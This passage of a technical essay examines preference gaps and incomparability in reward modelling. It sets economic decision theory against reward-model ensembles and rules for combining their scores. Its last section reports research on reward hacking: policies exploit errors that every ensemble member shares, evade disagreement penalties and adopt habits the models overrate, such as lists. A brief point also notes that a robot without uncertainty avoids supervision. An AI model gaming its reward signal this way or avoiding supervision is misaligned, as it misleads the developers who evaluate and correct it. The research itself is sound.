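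The analysis compares each person's whole set of decisions with utility maximization, which allows ties but no gaps, and with two models of incomplete preferences. According to Gerasimou, these three models together explained about 55% of subjects well, with utility maximization fitting best for 33% and incomplete preferences for 22%. The incomplete preferences often contained both indifference and indecision, in the distinct patterns that theory predicts. Gerasimou describes this as the first empirical documentation of the difference between the two.

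This is good evidence that some people have gaps that aren't ties. It is weaker evidence about how common they are, since no model fitted the remaining 45% of subjects well. Other experiments give different shares, and at least one attributes most apparent cases to randomness in choice. Laboratory behaviour may also be a poor guide to how often annotators find two texts incomparable.

### Indecision in beliefs and in tastes

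Economists have a precise version of the distinction between ignorance and conflict. In *Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (2012), Efe Ok, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella separate indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes. A person who is indecisive in beliefs has one utility function $u$ but a set $\mathcal{M}$ of probability distributions over what might happen. They weakly prefer $f$ to $g$ when

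$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[u(f)] \ge \mathbb{E}_\mu[u(g)] \quad \text{for every } \mu \in \mathcal{M}.$$

A person who is indecisive in tastes has one probability distribution $\mu$ but a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions, and the same inequality must hold for every $u \in \mathcal{U}$. The definitions of both kinds of indecision use this unanimity rule.

Incomparability differs from uncertainty because it can remain when nothing is uncertain. Someone with a single utility function ranks any two outcomes they are sure to get, however unsure they are about the world. If a person knows exactly how careers in law and music would turn out and still can't rank them, the indecision must come from their tastes.

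Besides the standard assumptions of continuity and independence, the theorem requires that for any gamble on uncertain events, there is some lottery with known odds over the same outcomes that the person likes at least as much as the gamble. A person whose preferences meet these conditions can be indecisive in beliefs or in tastes, but not both.

Having both kinds of indecision can violate the condition. Suppose a gamble leads to law if some event happens and to music if it doesn't, and the person puts the event's probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. One of the person's utility functions values only law and the other values only music. To be at least as good as the gamble under every combination of probability and utility function, a lottery would need to give law at least a 60% chance and music at least a 60% chance, which is impossible. People can still have both kinds of indecision, but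 by the theorem they must then break the condition.

Mathematically, an ensemble of reward models is a set of utility functions, which can also represent indecisive tastes, but the ensemble's spread measures ignorance. The set alone doesn't show whether it represents ignorance or indecisive tastes. More data can help distinguish them, because an ensemble's members should converge while a person's values may remain in conflict.

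### A person with two utilities who has to choose

Lemma 4 of Benavoli and colleagues works out how a person with two utility functions, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, will appear to a learning system when an annotation interface forces a choice between incomparable options. Suppose option $x$ leads option $y$ by $a$ on the first utility and by $b$ on the second, where either lead may be negative. The person improvises a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and picks $x$ if the weighted lead is positive:

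$$wa + (1-w)b > 0.$$

The weight changes from one occasion to the next. It follows a Beta distribution with mean $t$ and strength $s$, where a larger $s$ means a steadier weight. The weighted lead equals $b + w(a-b)$. For large $s$, the weight is roughly normal with standard deviation $\tau = \sqrt{t(1-t)/s}$, so the weighted lead is roughly normal with mean $ta + (1-t)b$ and standard deviation $\tau|a-b|$. This gives

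$$P(x \succ y) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{ta + (1-t)b}{\tau\,|a-b|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid. A noisy chooser with one utility function produces the same formula with a constant in the denominator. The torn person therefore looks like someone with the single utility $t\nu_1 + (1-t)\nu_2$ who makes more mistakes on some pairs than on others.

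With the career scores above, if $t = 0.5$ and $s = 25$, then $\tau = 0.1$. Between $L^+$ and $L$, the average lead is 0.1 and the noise is 0.02, so the person picks $L^+$ practically every time. Between $L^+$ and $M$, the average lead is also 0.1, but the noise is 0.82, so the person picks $L^+$ only about 55% of the time. Because the person splits evenly between $L$ and $M$, a Bradley-Terry model gives those two the same score. It must then predict the same probability for both comparisons, so it can't fit both. Forced choices thus contain some information about the conflict that the standard model cannot represent.

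The noise term is an imperfect sign of conflict. For differences of a given size, it is largest when $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs, but it can also be large when one option is far better on one utility and slightly better on the other. Reversals are a better sign because, with $w$ between 0 and 1, this person can change their mind about a pair only if the two utilities disagree about it.

The lemma also matters for deferral, because forced choices make a perfectly rational person's choices look noisy. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a robot without uncertainty will then always avoid supervision.

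The proposed remedy is to let people report incomparability. In Proposition 5, each payoff becomes a list of payoffs, one for each utility, and an action is dominated if an alternative beats it under the chosen rule for comparing lists. The person keeps the status quo unless the new option is better.

| The person's choices | The robot is certain of their utilities | The robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
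| Free of noise | Deferring is never dominated | Deferring is never dominated |
| Noisy | Deferring is always dominated | Depends on the case |

This result is weaker than it looks because an action that nothing dominates may be only one of several acceptable actions. Benavoli and colleagues also say that the results hold when one option is strictly better than the other, and that otherwise the robot remains undecided and does nothing.

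Outside that case the guarantee can fail. Suppose a robot believes that a new option will either add 10 to a person's first utility and take 1 from the second, or do the reverse, with equal probability. A person who decides by Pareto dominance would see a conflict either way and keep the status quo, so deferring adds nothing. Acting without asking dominates deferring because it adds 4.5 to each utility on average, and this average hides the conflict that the person was certain to find. Proposition 5 therefore restores the case for deferring on pairs that people can rank, but it does not apply to law and music.

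### A reward model with four labels

Drago and colleagues, writing in July 2026, build incomparability into the model of the annotator. The annotator compares two courses of action and answers "better", "worse", "equal" or "incomparable". Each course of action has $d$ utilities, one for each objective, and $\delta_i$ is the difference on objective $i$, with average $\bar\delta$. The four labels get the scores

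$$h_{\text{better}} = \tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\text{worse}} = -\tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i,$$

$$h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha, \qquad h_{\text{incomparable}} = \gamma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2} + \beta,$$

and each label's probability is proportional to $e^{h}$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how readily the annotator reports equality or incomparability, and $\gamma$ sets the sensitivity to conflict. With one objective and only the first two labels, this is the Bradley-Terry model. With two objectives, the square root equals $|\delta_1-\delta_2|/\sqrt2$. Up to a constant, this is the quantity that acts as noise in Lemma 4. Here it makes a separate answer more likely.

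With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the model gives these probabilities for the careers:

| Comparison | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ against $M$ | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| $L^+$ against $M$ | 5% | 4% | 12% | 79% |
| $L^+$ against $L$ | 19% | 16% | 47% | 18% |

The gap between law and music remains after the pay rise. The most likely label for $L^+$ against $L$ is "equal", because a difference of 0.2 is tiny on this scale, but $L^+$ still has the higher underlying utility. A system should therefore rank options by their learned utilities, not by the most likely label.

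Drago and colleagues warn against confusing incomparability with abstention. A learner abstains because it is uncertain, and it may do so even when one option is better in every respect. Incomparability in their sense requires a conflict between objectives, so it can't arise when one option dominates the other. Real annotators won't follow this distinction perfectly, and $\beta$ can account for some of the refusals that don't come from conflict. With suitable data, the model can separate this baseline from conflict, because scaling up all the differences between two options by the same factor increases only the conflict term.

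The extra label makes training harder. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the score difference, so it has no local minima where an optimizer could get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model of the four labels can have a convex loss if it behaves sensibly at the extremes. Sensible behavior here means that the most likely label is "equal" when all score differences are zero, "incomparable" when the objectives conflict enormously, and a clear preference when one option is enormously better on every objective.

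The proof follows a line along which one objective improves as the other worsens, with two equal options in the middle. It supposes that the loss for every label is convex and derives a contradiction:

1. At both ends of the line, "incomparable" is the likeliest of four labels, so its probability tends to more than a quarter and its loss to a finite limit. A convex function with finite limits at both ends is constant, so "incomparable" has the same probability $p$ everywhere on the line.
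2. In the middle, "equal" must be likelier than $p$, which means that $p$ is below one half. At the ends, "equal" must be less likely than $p$. A convex loss allows such a fall only if the probability of "equal" drops all the way to zero.
3. "Better" and "worse" then share the remaining $1-p$ at each end. Neither can reach $p$, so each has a probability above $1-2p$, which is positive. Their losses also have finite limits at both ends, so their probabilities are constant too.
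4. With three labels constant, "equal" must be constant as well. Its probability is zero at the ends, so it is zero in the middle, where it was supposed to be the likeliest label.

Losing convexity matters less for language models than it may seem, because a neural network's training loss isn't convex in its weights even under the Bradley-Terry model. But losing it does weaken Drago and colleagues' guarantee. If training stops at a local minimum, their error bound includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable pairs and doesn't shrink with more data. For two objectives, they give a procedure that avoids this term by solving a finite number of convex problems, but no efficient equivalent is known for three.

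Developers must also know the number of objectives in advance. This is a reasonable requirement for a self-driving car, where engineers can name speed and safety, but it is harder to meet for open-ended conversation. Developers could try several numbers and see which best predicts new answers. However, finding the smallest number of utilities that reproduces a given set of rankings and gaps is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. With four or more objectives, the model also can't guarantee both behaving sensibly at the extremes and favouring a clear preference over "incomparable" whenever one option dominates.

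Finally, a developer can't always recover the objectives from the labels. Even unlimited data of the right kind determines only the sum of an option's utilities, up to the usual constant, and how strongly the objectives conflict, up to a scale factor. With two objectives, this is enough to recover each one, except for the scale of the conflict and which objective is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the labels equally well, so a developer could predict which pairs of replies people will call incomparable without knowing which of their values conflict.

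## Does uncertainty remain a gap once it is turned into a score?

A developer who has trained several reward models can leave two replies unranked whenever the models disagree about them. But best-of-n selection and the usual training methods need one number for each reply, so the developer has to combine the models' scores, and whether a gap remains depends on how they do it.

Suppose reply $A$ recommends a career in law, reply $B$ recommends one in music, and $A^+$ is $A$ with a useful detail added. Two reward models score them as follows:

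| Reply | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 6 | 2 |
| $B$ | 3 | 5 |
| $A^+$ | 6.5 | 2.5 |

The unanimity rule ranks one reply above another only if both models do. It ranks $A^+$ above $A$ but does not rank $B$ against either. The pair $A$ and $B$ passes the sweetening test, so the rule has a preference gap.

### Five ways to combine the scores

The next table reduces each pair of scores to a single effective reward. The entropic rule is the formula that Hahami and colleagues derived using an adversary, here with the adversary's cost set to 1. Its optimistic version reverses the signs. The last two columns give the odds under the optimal policy when the reference policy makes the replies equally likely and the KL penalty weight is $\beta = 0.1$.

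| Rule | $A$ | $B$ | $A^+$ | Odds between $A$ and $B$ | Odds between $A^+$ and $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | Even | 148 to 1 for $A^+$ |
| Minimum | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 22,000 to 1 for $B$ | 148 to 1 for $B$ |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 20 to 1 for $B$ | 7 to 1 for $A^+$ |
| Entropic, pessimistic | 2.67 | 3.57 | 3.17 | 7,400 to 1 for $B$ | 50 to 1 for $B$ |
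| Entropic, optimistic | 5.33 | 4.43 | 5.83 | 7,400 to 1 for $A$ | 1.1 million to 1 for $A^+$ |

Taking the mean turns the gap into indifference, since $A$ and $B$ tie at 4. The added detail puts $A^+$ ahead of both by 0.5. The optimal policy multiplies the odds by $e^{\text{lead}/\beta}$, which here is $e^5$, or about 148.

The minimum gives a strict preference for $B$ over both versions of the law reply, and a policy trained on it recommends music almost every time. A developer who made only the small improvement to $A$ would see the same winner before and after, and might mistake this preference for a gap. The variance penalty also gives a strict preference for $B$ over $A$, but that preference reverses once $A$ has its extra detail.

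Changing the formula would not help. Let $f$ be any rule that gives each reply one number. If $f$ gives any credit for the added detail, then $f(A^+) > f(A)$, and $f(B)$ cannot equal both. So $B$ ranks strictly above or below at least one version of the law reply. The only way to avoid this is to set $f(A^+) = f(A)$, for instance by rounding scores coarsely, but that discards an improvement on which both models agree. Better calibration or a larger ensemble changes the inputs to $f$ but doesn't affect the argument. When two replies have the same mean but different spreads, averaging produces at most a tie, a pessimistic score favours the reply with the narrower spread, and an optimistic score favours the one with the wider spread.

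The spread of the raw scores depends on the arbitrary constant in each model's scores as well as on the reply, so a defender of pessimism cannot justify $B$'s lead just by saying that the models disagree less about it. Suppose the second model happens to add 10 to every score. The scores become (6, 12) for $A$ and (3, 15) for $B$, and each model's comparisons stay the same. But the minimum now favours $A$ by 6 to 3, and the variance penalty favours it by 8.1 to 5.4. The centring penalty that some developers use would fix the constants by convention, so the direction of the preference would depend partly on that convention.

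### Unanimity and the worst case

Decision theorists have studied both keeping a set of beliefs as a set and reducing it to a number. Their results apply here if we treat which reward model is right as an unknown state of the world. Each reply is then a bet whose reward depends on that state. Reply $A$ has a reward of 6 if the first model is right and 2 if the second is. A belief is a probability $p$ that the first model is right.

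The unanimity rule has a foundation in a theorem that Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, proved in a paper first circulated in 1986. Bewley started from standard axioms of choice under uncertainty and dropped completeness. Let $x$ and $y$ be lists of payoffs, one for each state. The main remaining axioms are:

- Strict preference is transitive, and nobody prefers an option to itself.
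- An option that pays more in some state and no less in any other is better.
- A small enough change in an option never overturns a strict preference.
- Mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was (independence).

Bewley showed that anyone who satisfies these axioms, along with some technical ones about known probabilities and new information, behaves as if they had a set $\Pi$ of probability distributions over the states and preferred $x$ to $y$ exactly when

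$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[x] > \mathbb{E}_\pi[y] \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi.$$

Independence implies that $x$ beats $y$ exactly when $x - y$ beats a payoff of zero in every state, so it is enough to know the set $K$ of lists that beat zero. $K$ is a convex cone, because mixing two members or scaling one up gives another member. It contains every list with gains and no losses, but not zero itself. A standard separation theorem then implies that $K$ consists of exactly those lists with a positive expected value under every distribution in some set, and that set is $\Pi$. If $\Pi$ has only one member, the person is an ordinary maximizer of expected utility and has no gaps.

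The worst-case approach comes from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, whose maxmin rule of 1989 keeps completeness and weakens independence. It also uses a set of distributions, but ranks each option by its lowest expected value across the set. The same beliefs can therefore give a gap under one rule and none under the other. Suppose $p$ could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6:

| Reply | Expected value at $p = 0.4$ | Expected value at $p = 0.6$ | Lowest |
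|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 3.6 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| $B$ | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| $A^+$ | 4.1 | 4.9 | 4.1 |

At $p = 0.4$, $B$ beats both versions of the law reply, and at $p = 0.6$ it loses to both, so unanimity doesn't rank $B$ against either. Maxmin ranks $B$ above $A$ and below $A^+$. If $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1, unanimity requires a reply to do better under each reward model separately, and maxmin becomes the minimum rule.

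*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) shows how the two rules are connected. It gives a decision maker two rankings. The "objectively rational" ranking contains only the preferences she could convince others are right. The "subjectively rational" ranking contains choices nobody could convince her are wrong, and it has to be complete because she must eventually choose. The paper compares the two rankings to criminal law, where a court convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, and civil law, where it has to rule for one side or the other on whatever evidence there is.

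They then prove that if each ranking satisfies its own basic axioms, two further axioms hold exactly when one set of distributions generates both rankings, by unanimity for the objective one and by maxmin for the subjective one. The two axioms are:

- **Consistency.** If the objective ranking puts $f$ at least level with $g$, so does the subjective one.
- **Caution.** If $f$ pays the same in every state, and the objective ranking does not put $g$ at least level with $f$, then the subjective ranking puts $f$ at least level with $g$.

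The Caution axiom turns a gap into a preference for the safer option. This assumption does not come from the evidence, and Gilboa and Maccheroni's group themselves call it "quite extreme". To adapt an example of theirs, suppose 19 of 20 reward models score a reply at 1 and the last scores it at −0.01. If any belief about which model is right is allowed, maxmin ranks this reply below one that all 20 models score at 0.

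Gilboa and colleagues treat Consistency as fundamental and Caution as one possibility among several. A decision maker could instead pick a single distribution from the set and maximize expected value. With $p = 0.5$, this is the mean rule. The mean and the minimum therefore both respect every unanimous ranking, but they use different rules to rank the remaining pairs. The reward models' disagreement gives no reason to choose one rule over the other.

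The variance penalty violates even Consistency. With $\lambda = 1$, reply $A$ gets $4 - 4 = 0$, so it ranks below a reply that both models score at 1, even though both models score $A$ above 1. A $\lambda$ of 1 is not unusual, since Hahami and colleagues' formula gives that value for $\beta = 0.5$.

### Where the analogy is loose

Maxmin compares payoffs across states, so it needs them to be on a common scale. Two reward models trained on comparisons don't share a scale, which is why the added constant could reverse the minimum rule. Unanimity avoids this problem because it compares replies only within each model.

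The economists' unknown state also has a definite answer, whereas the members of an ensemble may all be wrong. Developers choose how many members to train, and under strict unanimity that number strongly affects how many pairs are ranked. If each member independently has a 90% chance of ranking a pair correctly, all members of a five-member ensemble are right 59% of the time, compared with 12% for an ensemble of twenty. The larger ensemble should give better information, yet it would leave more pairs unranked.

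A third difference is the kind of gap involved. The theorem by Gilboa and colleagues assumes that the person can rank any two certain outcomes, so every gap comes from ignorance about the state. They discuss whether other gaps could be modelled as uncertainty too. Someone choosing between a small rental car and a comfortable one may be torn because they don't know how much they will drive, which is natural to treat as uncertainty. Someone who knows a restaurant well and can't decide between steak and lobster has nothing comparable to find out. One can still postulate an unknown "well-being function" that the diner is trying to maximize, but Gilboa and colleagues doubt that this is the most convenient or intuitive model. A person who knows all about law and music and is still torn between them is like the diner.

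### Ranking by the difference between two replies

The collapse happens because $f$ looks at one reply at a time. A rule that looks at two replies together can keep the gap, as the threshold of two standard deviations on the lead did for the careers in law and music while data were scarce. To state that rule for any threshold, write $m(y,y')$ for the average lead of $y$ over $y'$ across the reward models, and $s(y,y')$ for the standard deviation of that lead. The confidence rule prefers $y$ to $y'$ only if

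$$m(y,y') > c\, s(y,y'),$$

where $c$ sets how much confidence the developer requires. Statisticians have tools for estimating both quantities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field from a statistical perspective, describes how to build confidence intervals for "reward contrasts", meaning differences between rewards, once a reward model takes the form of a regression on differences in features.

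A rule for pairs could in principle go round in circles, preferring $y$ to $y'$, $y'$ to $y''$ and $y''$ to $y$. This one can't. The lead of $y$ over $y''$ is the sum of the other two leads. Since a covariance never exceeds the product of the two standard deviations,

$$s(y,y'')^2 \le s(y,y')^2 + s(y',y'')^2 + 2\,s(y,y')\,s(y',y'') = \big[s(y,y') + s(y',y'')\big]^2.$$

This is the triangle inequality for standard deviations. If the rule prefers $y$ to $y'$ and $y'$ to $y''$, then

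$$m(y,y'') = m(y,y') + m(y',y'') > c\,\big[s(y,y') + s(y',y'')\big] \ge c\,s(y,y''),$$

so it also prefers $y$ to $y''$.

Counting votes among the reward models would be less safe, even if the rule required a large majority. If eleven reward models rank eleven replies in the same circular order, but each starts at a different reply, then ten of the eleven models prefer each reply to the next one in the circle. A rule that required 90% agreement would therefore rank every reply above its successor, and its preferences would form a cycle.

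In the example, the confidence rule gives:

| Pair | Lead under each model | Mean | Standard deviation | Result at $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ over $B$ | 3, −3 | 0 | 3 | Unranked |
| $A^+$ over $B$ | 3.5, −2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | Unranked |
| $A^+$ over $A$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $A^+$ preferred |

This is the unanimity ranking, because for two models with leads $d_1$ and $d_2$, the mean is $(d_1+d_2)/2$ and the standard deviation is $|d_1-d_2|/2$, so the mean exceeds the standard deviation exactly when the smaller lead is positive. The gap also remains at lower thresholds. $A^+$ stays unranked against $B$ as long as $3c$ is at least 0.5, or $c$ is at least about 0.17. For smaller $c$, the detail is enough to settle the choice.

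With more than two models, the confidence rule and the unanimity rule can give different results. If five models give leads of 1, 1, 1, 1 and −0.5, the mean of 0.7 exceeds the standard deviation of 0.6, so the confidence rule at $c = 1$ ranks the pair despite the one negative lead, which seems sensible. But if the leads are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 5, the mean is 1.08 and the standard deviation is 1.96. The rule then declines to rank the pair, even though all five leads are positive, because the one large lead inflates the standard deviation. A developer could avoid this by also accepting any unanimous ranking, though the combined rule would need its own check for circles.

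The rule has a second reading that ties it back to Bewley's. Let $\mu$ be the list of average scores for the candidate replies and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, and consider all the reward functions within $c$ standard deviations of the average:

$$\mathcal{E}_c = \{\,r : (r-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (r-\mu) \le c^2\,\}.$$

The smallest lead that any of them gives $y$ over $y'$ is $m(y,y') - c\,s(y,y')$. The confidence rule is therefore a unanimity rule for this larger set of reward functions, most of which are not in the ensemble. With two models, the set is a line segment. At $c = 1$ it contains every weighted average of the two models (any $p$ from 0 to 1), and at $c = 0.2$ it contains those with $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

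### What separate uncertainties lose

All of this depends on how the two scores vary together. The scores of $A$ and $A^+$ each have a standard deviation of 2, but they always rise and fall by the same amount, so the lead is certain. A system that stored only a variance for each reply, and treated the errors as independent, would compute the standard deviation of the lead as $\sqrt{4+4} \approx 2.83$. At $c = 1$, it would report uncertainty about whether adding a useful detail made the reply better.

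Lowering the threshold $c$ doesn't solve the problem. $A^+$ leads both $A$ and $B$ by 0.5, but $B$ has a standard deviation of only 1, so the same calculation for $A^+$ and $B$ gives $\sqrt{4+1} \approx 2.24$. Ranking $A^+$ above $A$ requires $c$ to be below 0.18, while leaving $A^+$ and $B$ unranked requires it to be at least 0.22, so any threshold low enough to recognize the improvement also removes the gap.

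In real reward models, assuming independence can greatly overstate the standard deviation of the lead. On Banerjee and colleagues' reasoning questions, it would be overstated about tenfold, judging by the average variances and supposing that both answers' scores varied equally.

Current practice often goes further and compares separate intervals, as *RewardUQ* does. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for choosing which pairs of replies to have labelled, likewise calculates its lower bound on a preference probability from the worst-case difference between the two replies' bounds. A wide margin may do little harm when choosing what to label, but it has a known defect as a model of preference.

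In *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020) studied people who choose $f$ over $g$ only if the worst case for $f$ beats the best case for $g$. They proved that such preferences respect dominance, the principle that an option which is better in every state is better overall, only if they reduce to ordinary expected utility. So if the rule leaves gaps, it must miss some obvious improvements. The intervals for $A$ and $A^+$ run from 2 to 6 and from 2.5 to 6.5. The rule compares the bottom of the interval for $A^+$, 2.5, with the top of the interval for $A$, 6, so it judges $A^+$ as if the second model were right and $A$ as if the first were. Echenique and colleagues use the rule to describe people who know the range of results an action can have but can't tell which result goes with which state. They suggest it may explain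 why some bidders overbid in auctions where an honest bid is always at least as good. An ensemble doesn't have this limitation, because it holds the score that each member gives to each reply.

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) uses a worked example to compare the main rules when there are more than two options. A person can choose among six bets on a coin that lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%.

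| Rule | Bets it keeps |
|---|---|
| Highest worst-case expected value | 5 |
| Highest best-case expected value | 2 |
| Drop a bet if another beats it at every probability | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Drop a bet if its whole interval lies below another's | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |

Bet 1 pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. Bet 6 pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. Their expected values range from 1.12 to 2.80 and from 0.93 to 2.78, which overlap almost completely, but bet 1 is better at every admissible probability. We can see this only by taking the difference between their expected values at each probability. Troffaes also observes that the last two rules keep fewer options as beliefs become more precise, whereas the worst-case and best-case rules usually pick a single option even in complete ignorance. A developer who saw only the option picked by a worst-case or best-case rule couldn't tell whether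 the choice was well-founded or arbitrary.

Comparing differences takes more computation. For $n$ options, Troffaes counts $2n$ bounds for separate intervals and $n^2 - n$ for pairwise differences, or 128 and 4,032 for 64 replies. This adds little work for reward models, because each model still scores each reply once and the rest is subtraction. Troffaes also suggests using the intervals as a quick first filter, since any option they eliminate would fail the pairwise test too.

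### How high to set the threshold

The confidence rule leaves $c$ unspecified, and a single value may not suit every decision. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, argues that a preference should be indeterminate when the person's confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. In Hill's example, someone has watched fifteen draws from an urn, nine of them black. They may accept a bet that wins \$15 on black and loses \$10 on white, but be unable to decide about one that wins \$1.5 million and loses \$1 million.

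A fixed $c$ can't reproduce this. If the estimated share of black balls is 60%, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points, the small bet is worth \$5 on average with a standard deviation of about \$3.20. The mean is 1.6 times the standard deviation, and multiplying the stakes by 100,000 doesn't change that ratio. The rule therefore accepts both bets at $c = 1.5$ and neither at $c = 2$. To treat them differently, a developer would have to raise $c$ with the stakes. A reward model might then rank two greetings on slight evidence but leave two pieces of medical advice unranked.

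That flexibility means preferences may no longer be transitive, because the proof of transitivity used the same $c$ for all three pairs. Hill accepts that a person could prefer each bet in a long series to the slightly smaller one before it, starting from no bet, and still have no preference between the million-dollar bet and no bet. Hill therefore requires transitivity only where the preferences are determinate. This may be reasonable for a person, but it is a problem for an algorithm that sorts replies by comparing them two at a time.

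Hill distinguishes two strategies for someone who has to choose anyway. One is to use only beliefs held with enough confidence for the stakes, as a government does when it bases its climate policy on full scientific certainties. The other is to follow hunches, as an entrepreneur does when trusting a gut feeling. Taking the minimum over a wide set of reward functions resembles the cautious strategy, and taking the mean resembles following a hunch.

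### Carrying differences into training

Ordinary reinforcement learning still can't use a ranking with gaps. Recording "unranked" as a difference of zero and averaging would bring the collapse back, as happened when a judge's ties entered the training signal. But an objective can score whole policies instead of single replies. Zhang and colleagues' objective does this by maximizing the worst-case improvement over a set of reference answers.

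We can apply that objective to the two reward models, using replies sampled from the reference policy as the reference answers. If $A^+$ and $B$ start out equally likely, moving a share $q$ of the probability from $B$ to $A^+$ gains $3.5q$ under the first model and loses $2.5q$ under the second. Moving it the other way loses $3.5q$ under the first. Either move has a negative worst case, so the policy keeps $A^+$ and $B$ equally likely, as it would have kept $A$ and $B$. If all three replies start with a third of the probability each, and we ignore the KL penalty, the optimum makes the improvement by moving all of $A$'s share to $A^+$ and preserves the gap by leaving $B$ with its third.

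The objective relies on the reference policy. It ranks every pair of policies, and it strictly prefers the reference policy's mix of law and music recommendations to any other mix. If the reference policy had recommended law 90% of the time, the trained policy would have too. This resembles the inertia assumption that Bewley added to the unanimity rule, under which people leave the status quo only for something they prefer.

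The form of the penalty matters as well. If $d$ is the change in the probabilities of the replies, the worst case over the set $\mathcal{E}_c$ is

$$\mu^\top d - c\,\sqrt{d^\top \Sigma\, d}.$$

For a shift of $q$ from $B$ to $A^+$ this equals $0.5q - 3cq$. The gain and the penalty are both proportional to $q$, so for any $c$ above 0.17 the total is negative however small the shift, and the policy doesn't move at all. A penalty on the variance grows with $q^2$ instead, so the gain always outweighs it for a small enough shift, and the policy moves some way toward $A^+$.

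Banerjee and colleagues use the variance to find the small policy update least likely to make the policy worse than the reference policy. They prove that, when reward errors are normally distributed, the best measure of the update's size is $d^\top \Sigma\, d$, where $d$ is the change in the policy and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the reward errors. In a simulated choice among three options, taking the variances into account cut the chance of ending up worse off from 39% to 0.15%. The method doesn't preserve a gap, however, because any nonzero lead in reward still moves the policy, though less far when the lead is uncertain. Their practical algorithm also converts the covariance into a transformation of the reward to fit existing training pipelines, so each reply again gets a single number.

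## Does the uncertainty signal survive optimization against it?

Comparing replies in pairs leaves law and music unranked only while the reward models disagree about which is better. Their disagreement depends on the replies they score, and training changes which replies the policy writes.

Developers can lose a preference gap in two ways. The reward models may disagree, as they should, but a formula then turns the disagreement into a ranking, as the mean and the minimum did. Or the models may all agree on a ranking that people don't hold, so there is no disagreement to preserve. Comparing replies in pairs fixes only the first problem.

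### How a policy gets around the penalty

Suppose developers train a policy on an ensemble's average score minus a penalty for disagreement. The policy can increase its reward by writing better replies, or by writing replies that every model overrates by a similar amount, because these get a high average and almost no penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns of the same problem when an agent plans with a learned model of its surroundings, since maximizing predicted returns leads the agent to situations that the model predicts poorly.

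Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error. In a simple version of their set-up, reward model $j$ scores an answer at

$$r_j = q + c + u_j,$$

where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $c$ is an error that all the models share and $u_j$ is the model's own error. Disagreement depends only on the $u_j$, since $q$ and $c$ are the same for every model. If the errors are independent, the average score of $J$ models has an error with variance $\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_u^2/J$, and adding models shrinks only the second term.

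Suppose 1,000 answers are equally good, and each reward model's score contains two normally distributed errors, one of its own with a standard deviation of 1 and one shared by all the models with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single model then overrates its top-scoring answer by about 3.6 on average. Averaging five models reduces this to 2.2, and averaging 100 reduces it to 1.7. Adding more models can't reduce it below 1.6, and a penalty on disagreement can't remove the shared error that remains, because the models don't disagree about it.

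For $K$ answers, Afrin and Shihab bound the average overstatement by $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, where $v$ limits the spread of the error in the average score. The bound also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay within the same limit given everything observed so far. That condition is unlikely to hold for a policy that has learned over thousands of steps what the models overrate.

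They also prove that nothing computed from the scores can reveal a shared error. Suppose every model gives a bulleted answer 2 points more than the same answer in prose. Perhaps people value the bullets that much, or perhaps they don't care and every model is wrong by 2. The scores and the disagreement between models are the same in both cases, so developers need outside evidence to tell them apart, such as human judgments or an exact checker. A single stronger AI judge may not be enough, because noise in its ratings looks like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab therefore compare the ensemble with two judges whose errors are independent.

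### What 25 reward models had in common

The best-known evidence of shared errors comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who trained 25 reward models for each task and model size in 2023. Models from different pretraining runs often disagreed about which answer was best.

The reward models' disagreement also grew under optimization. While training a summarization policy, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and was much lower between models from different pretraining runs. Developers would want an uncertainty signal to increase in this way, since the policy was moving away from the data.

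Ensembles turned that disagreement into a modest gain in best-of-n selection of summaries, judged by a larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five models from different pretraining runs selected summaries that beat the starting policy's 90% of the time. Averaging five models that shared a pretraining run gave 87.3%, and single models gave 85.3%. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average made little difference, and taking the minimum score was generally worse, so most of the benefit came from averaging out individual errors.

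The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it could make the same mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used a separate language model that wasn't trained on those comparisons as the judge, they found more overoptimization in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

They then looked for habits that policies had picked up from the ensembles:

- On a dataset of helpful conversations, about half of the trained policy's answers contained lists. In the human comparisons the share was about 8%, among both preferred and rejected answers.
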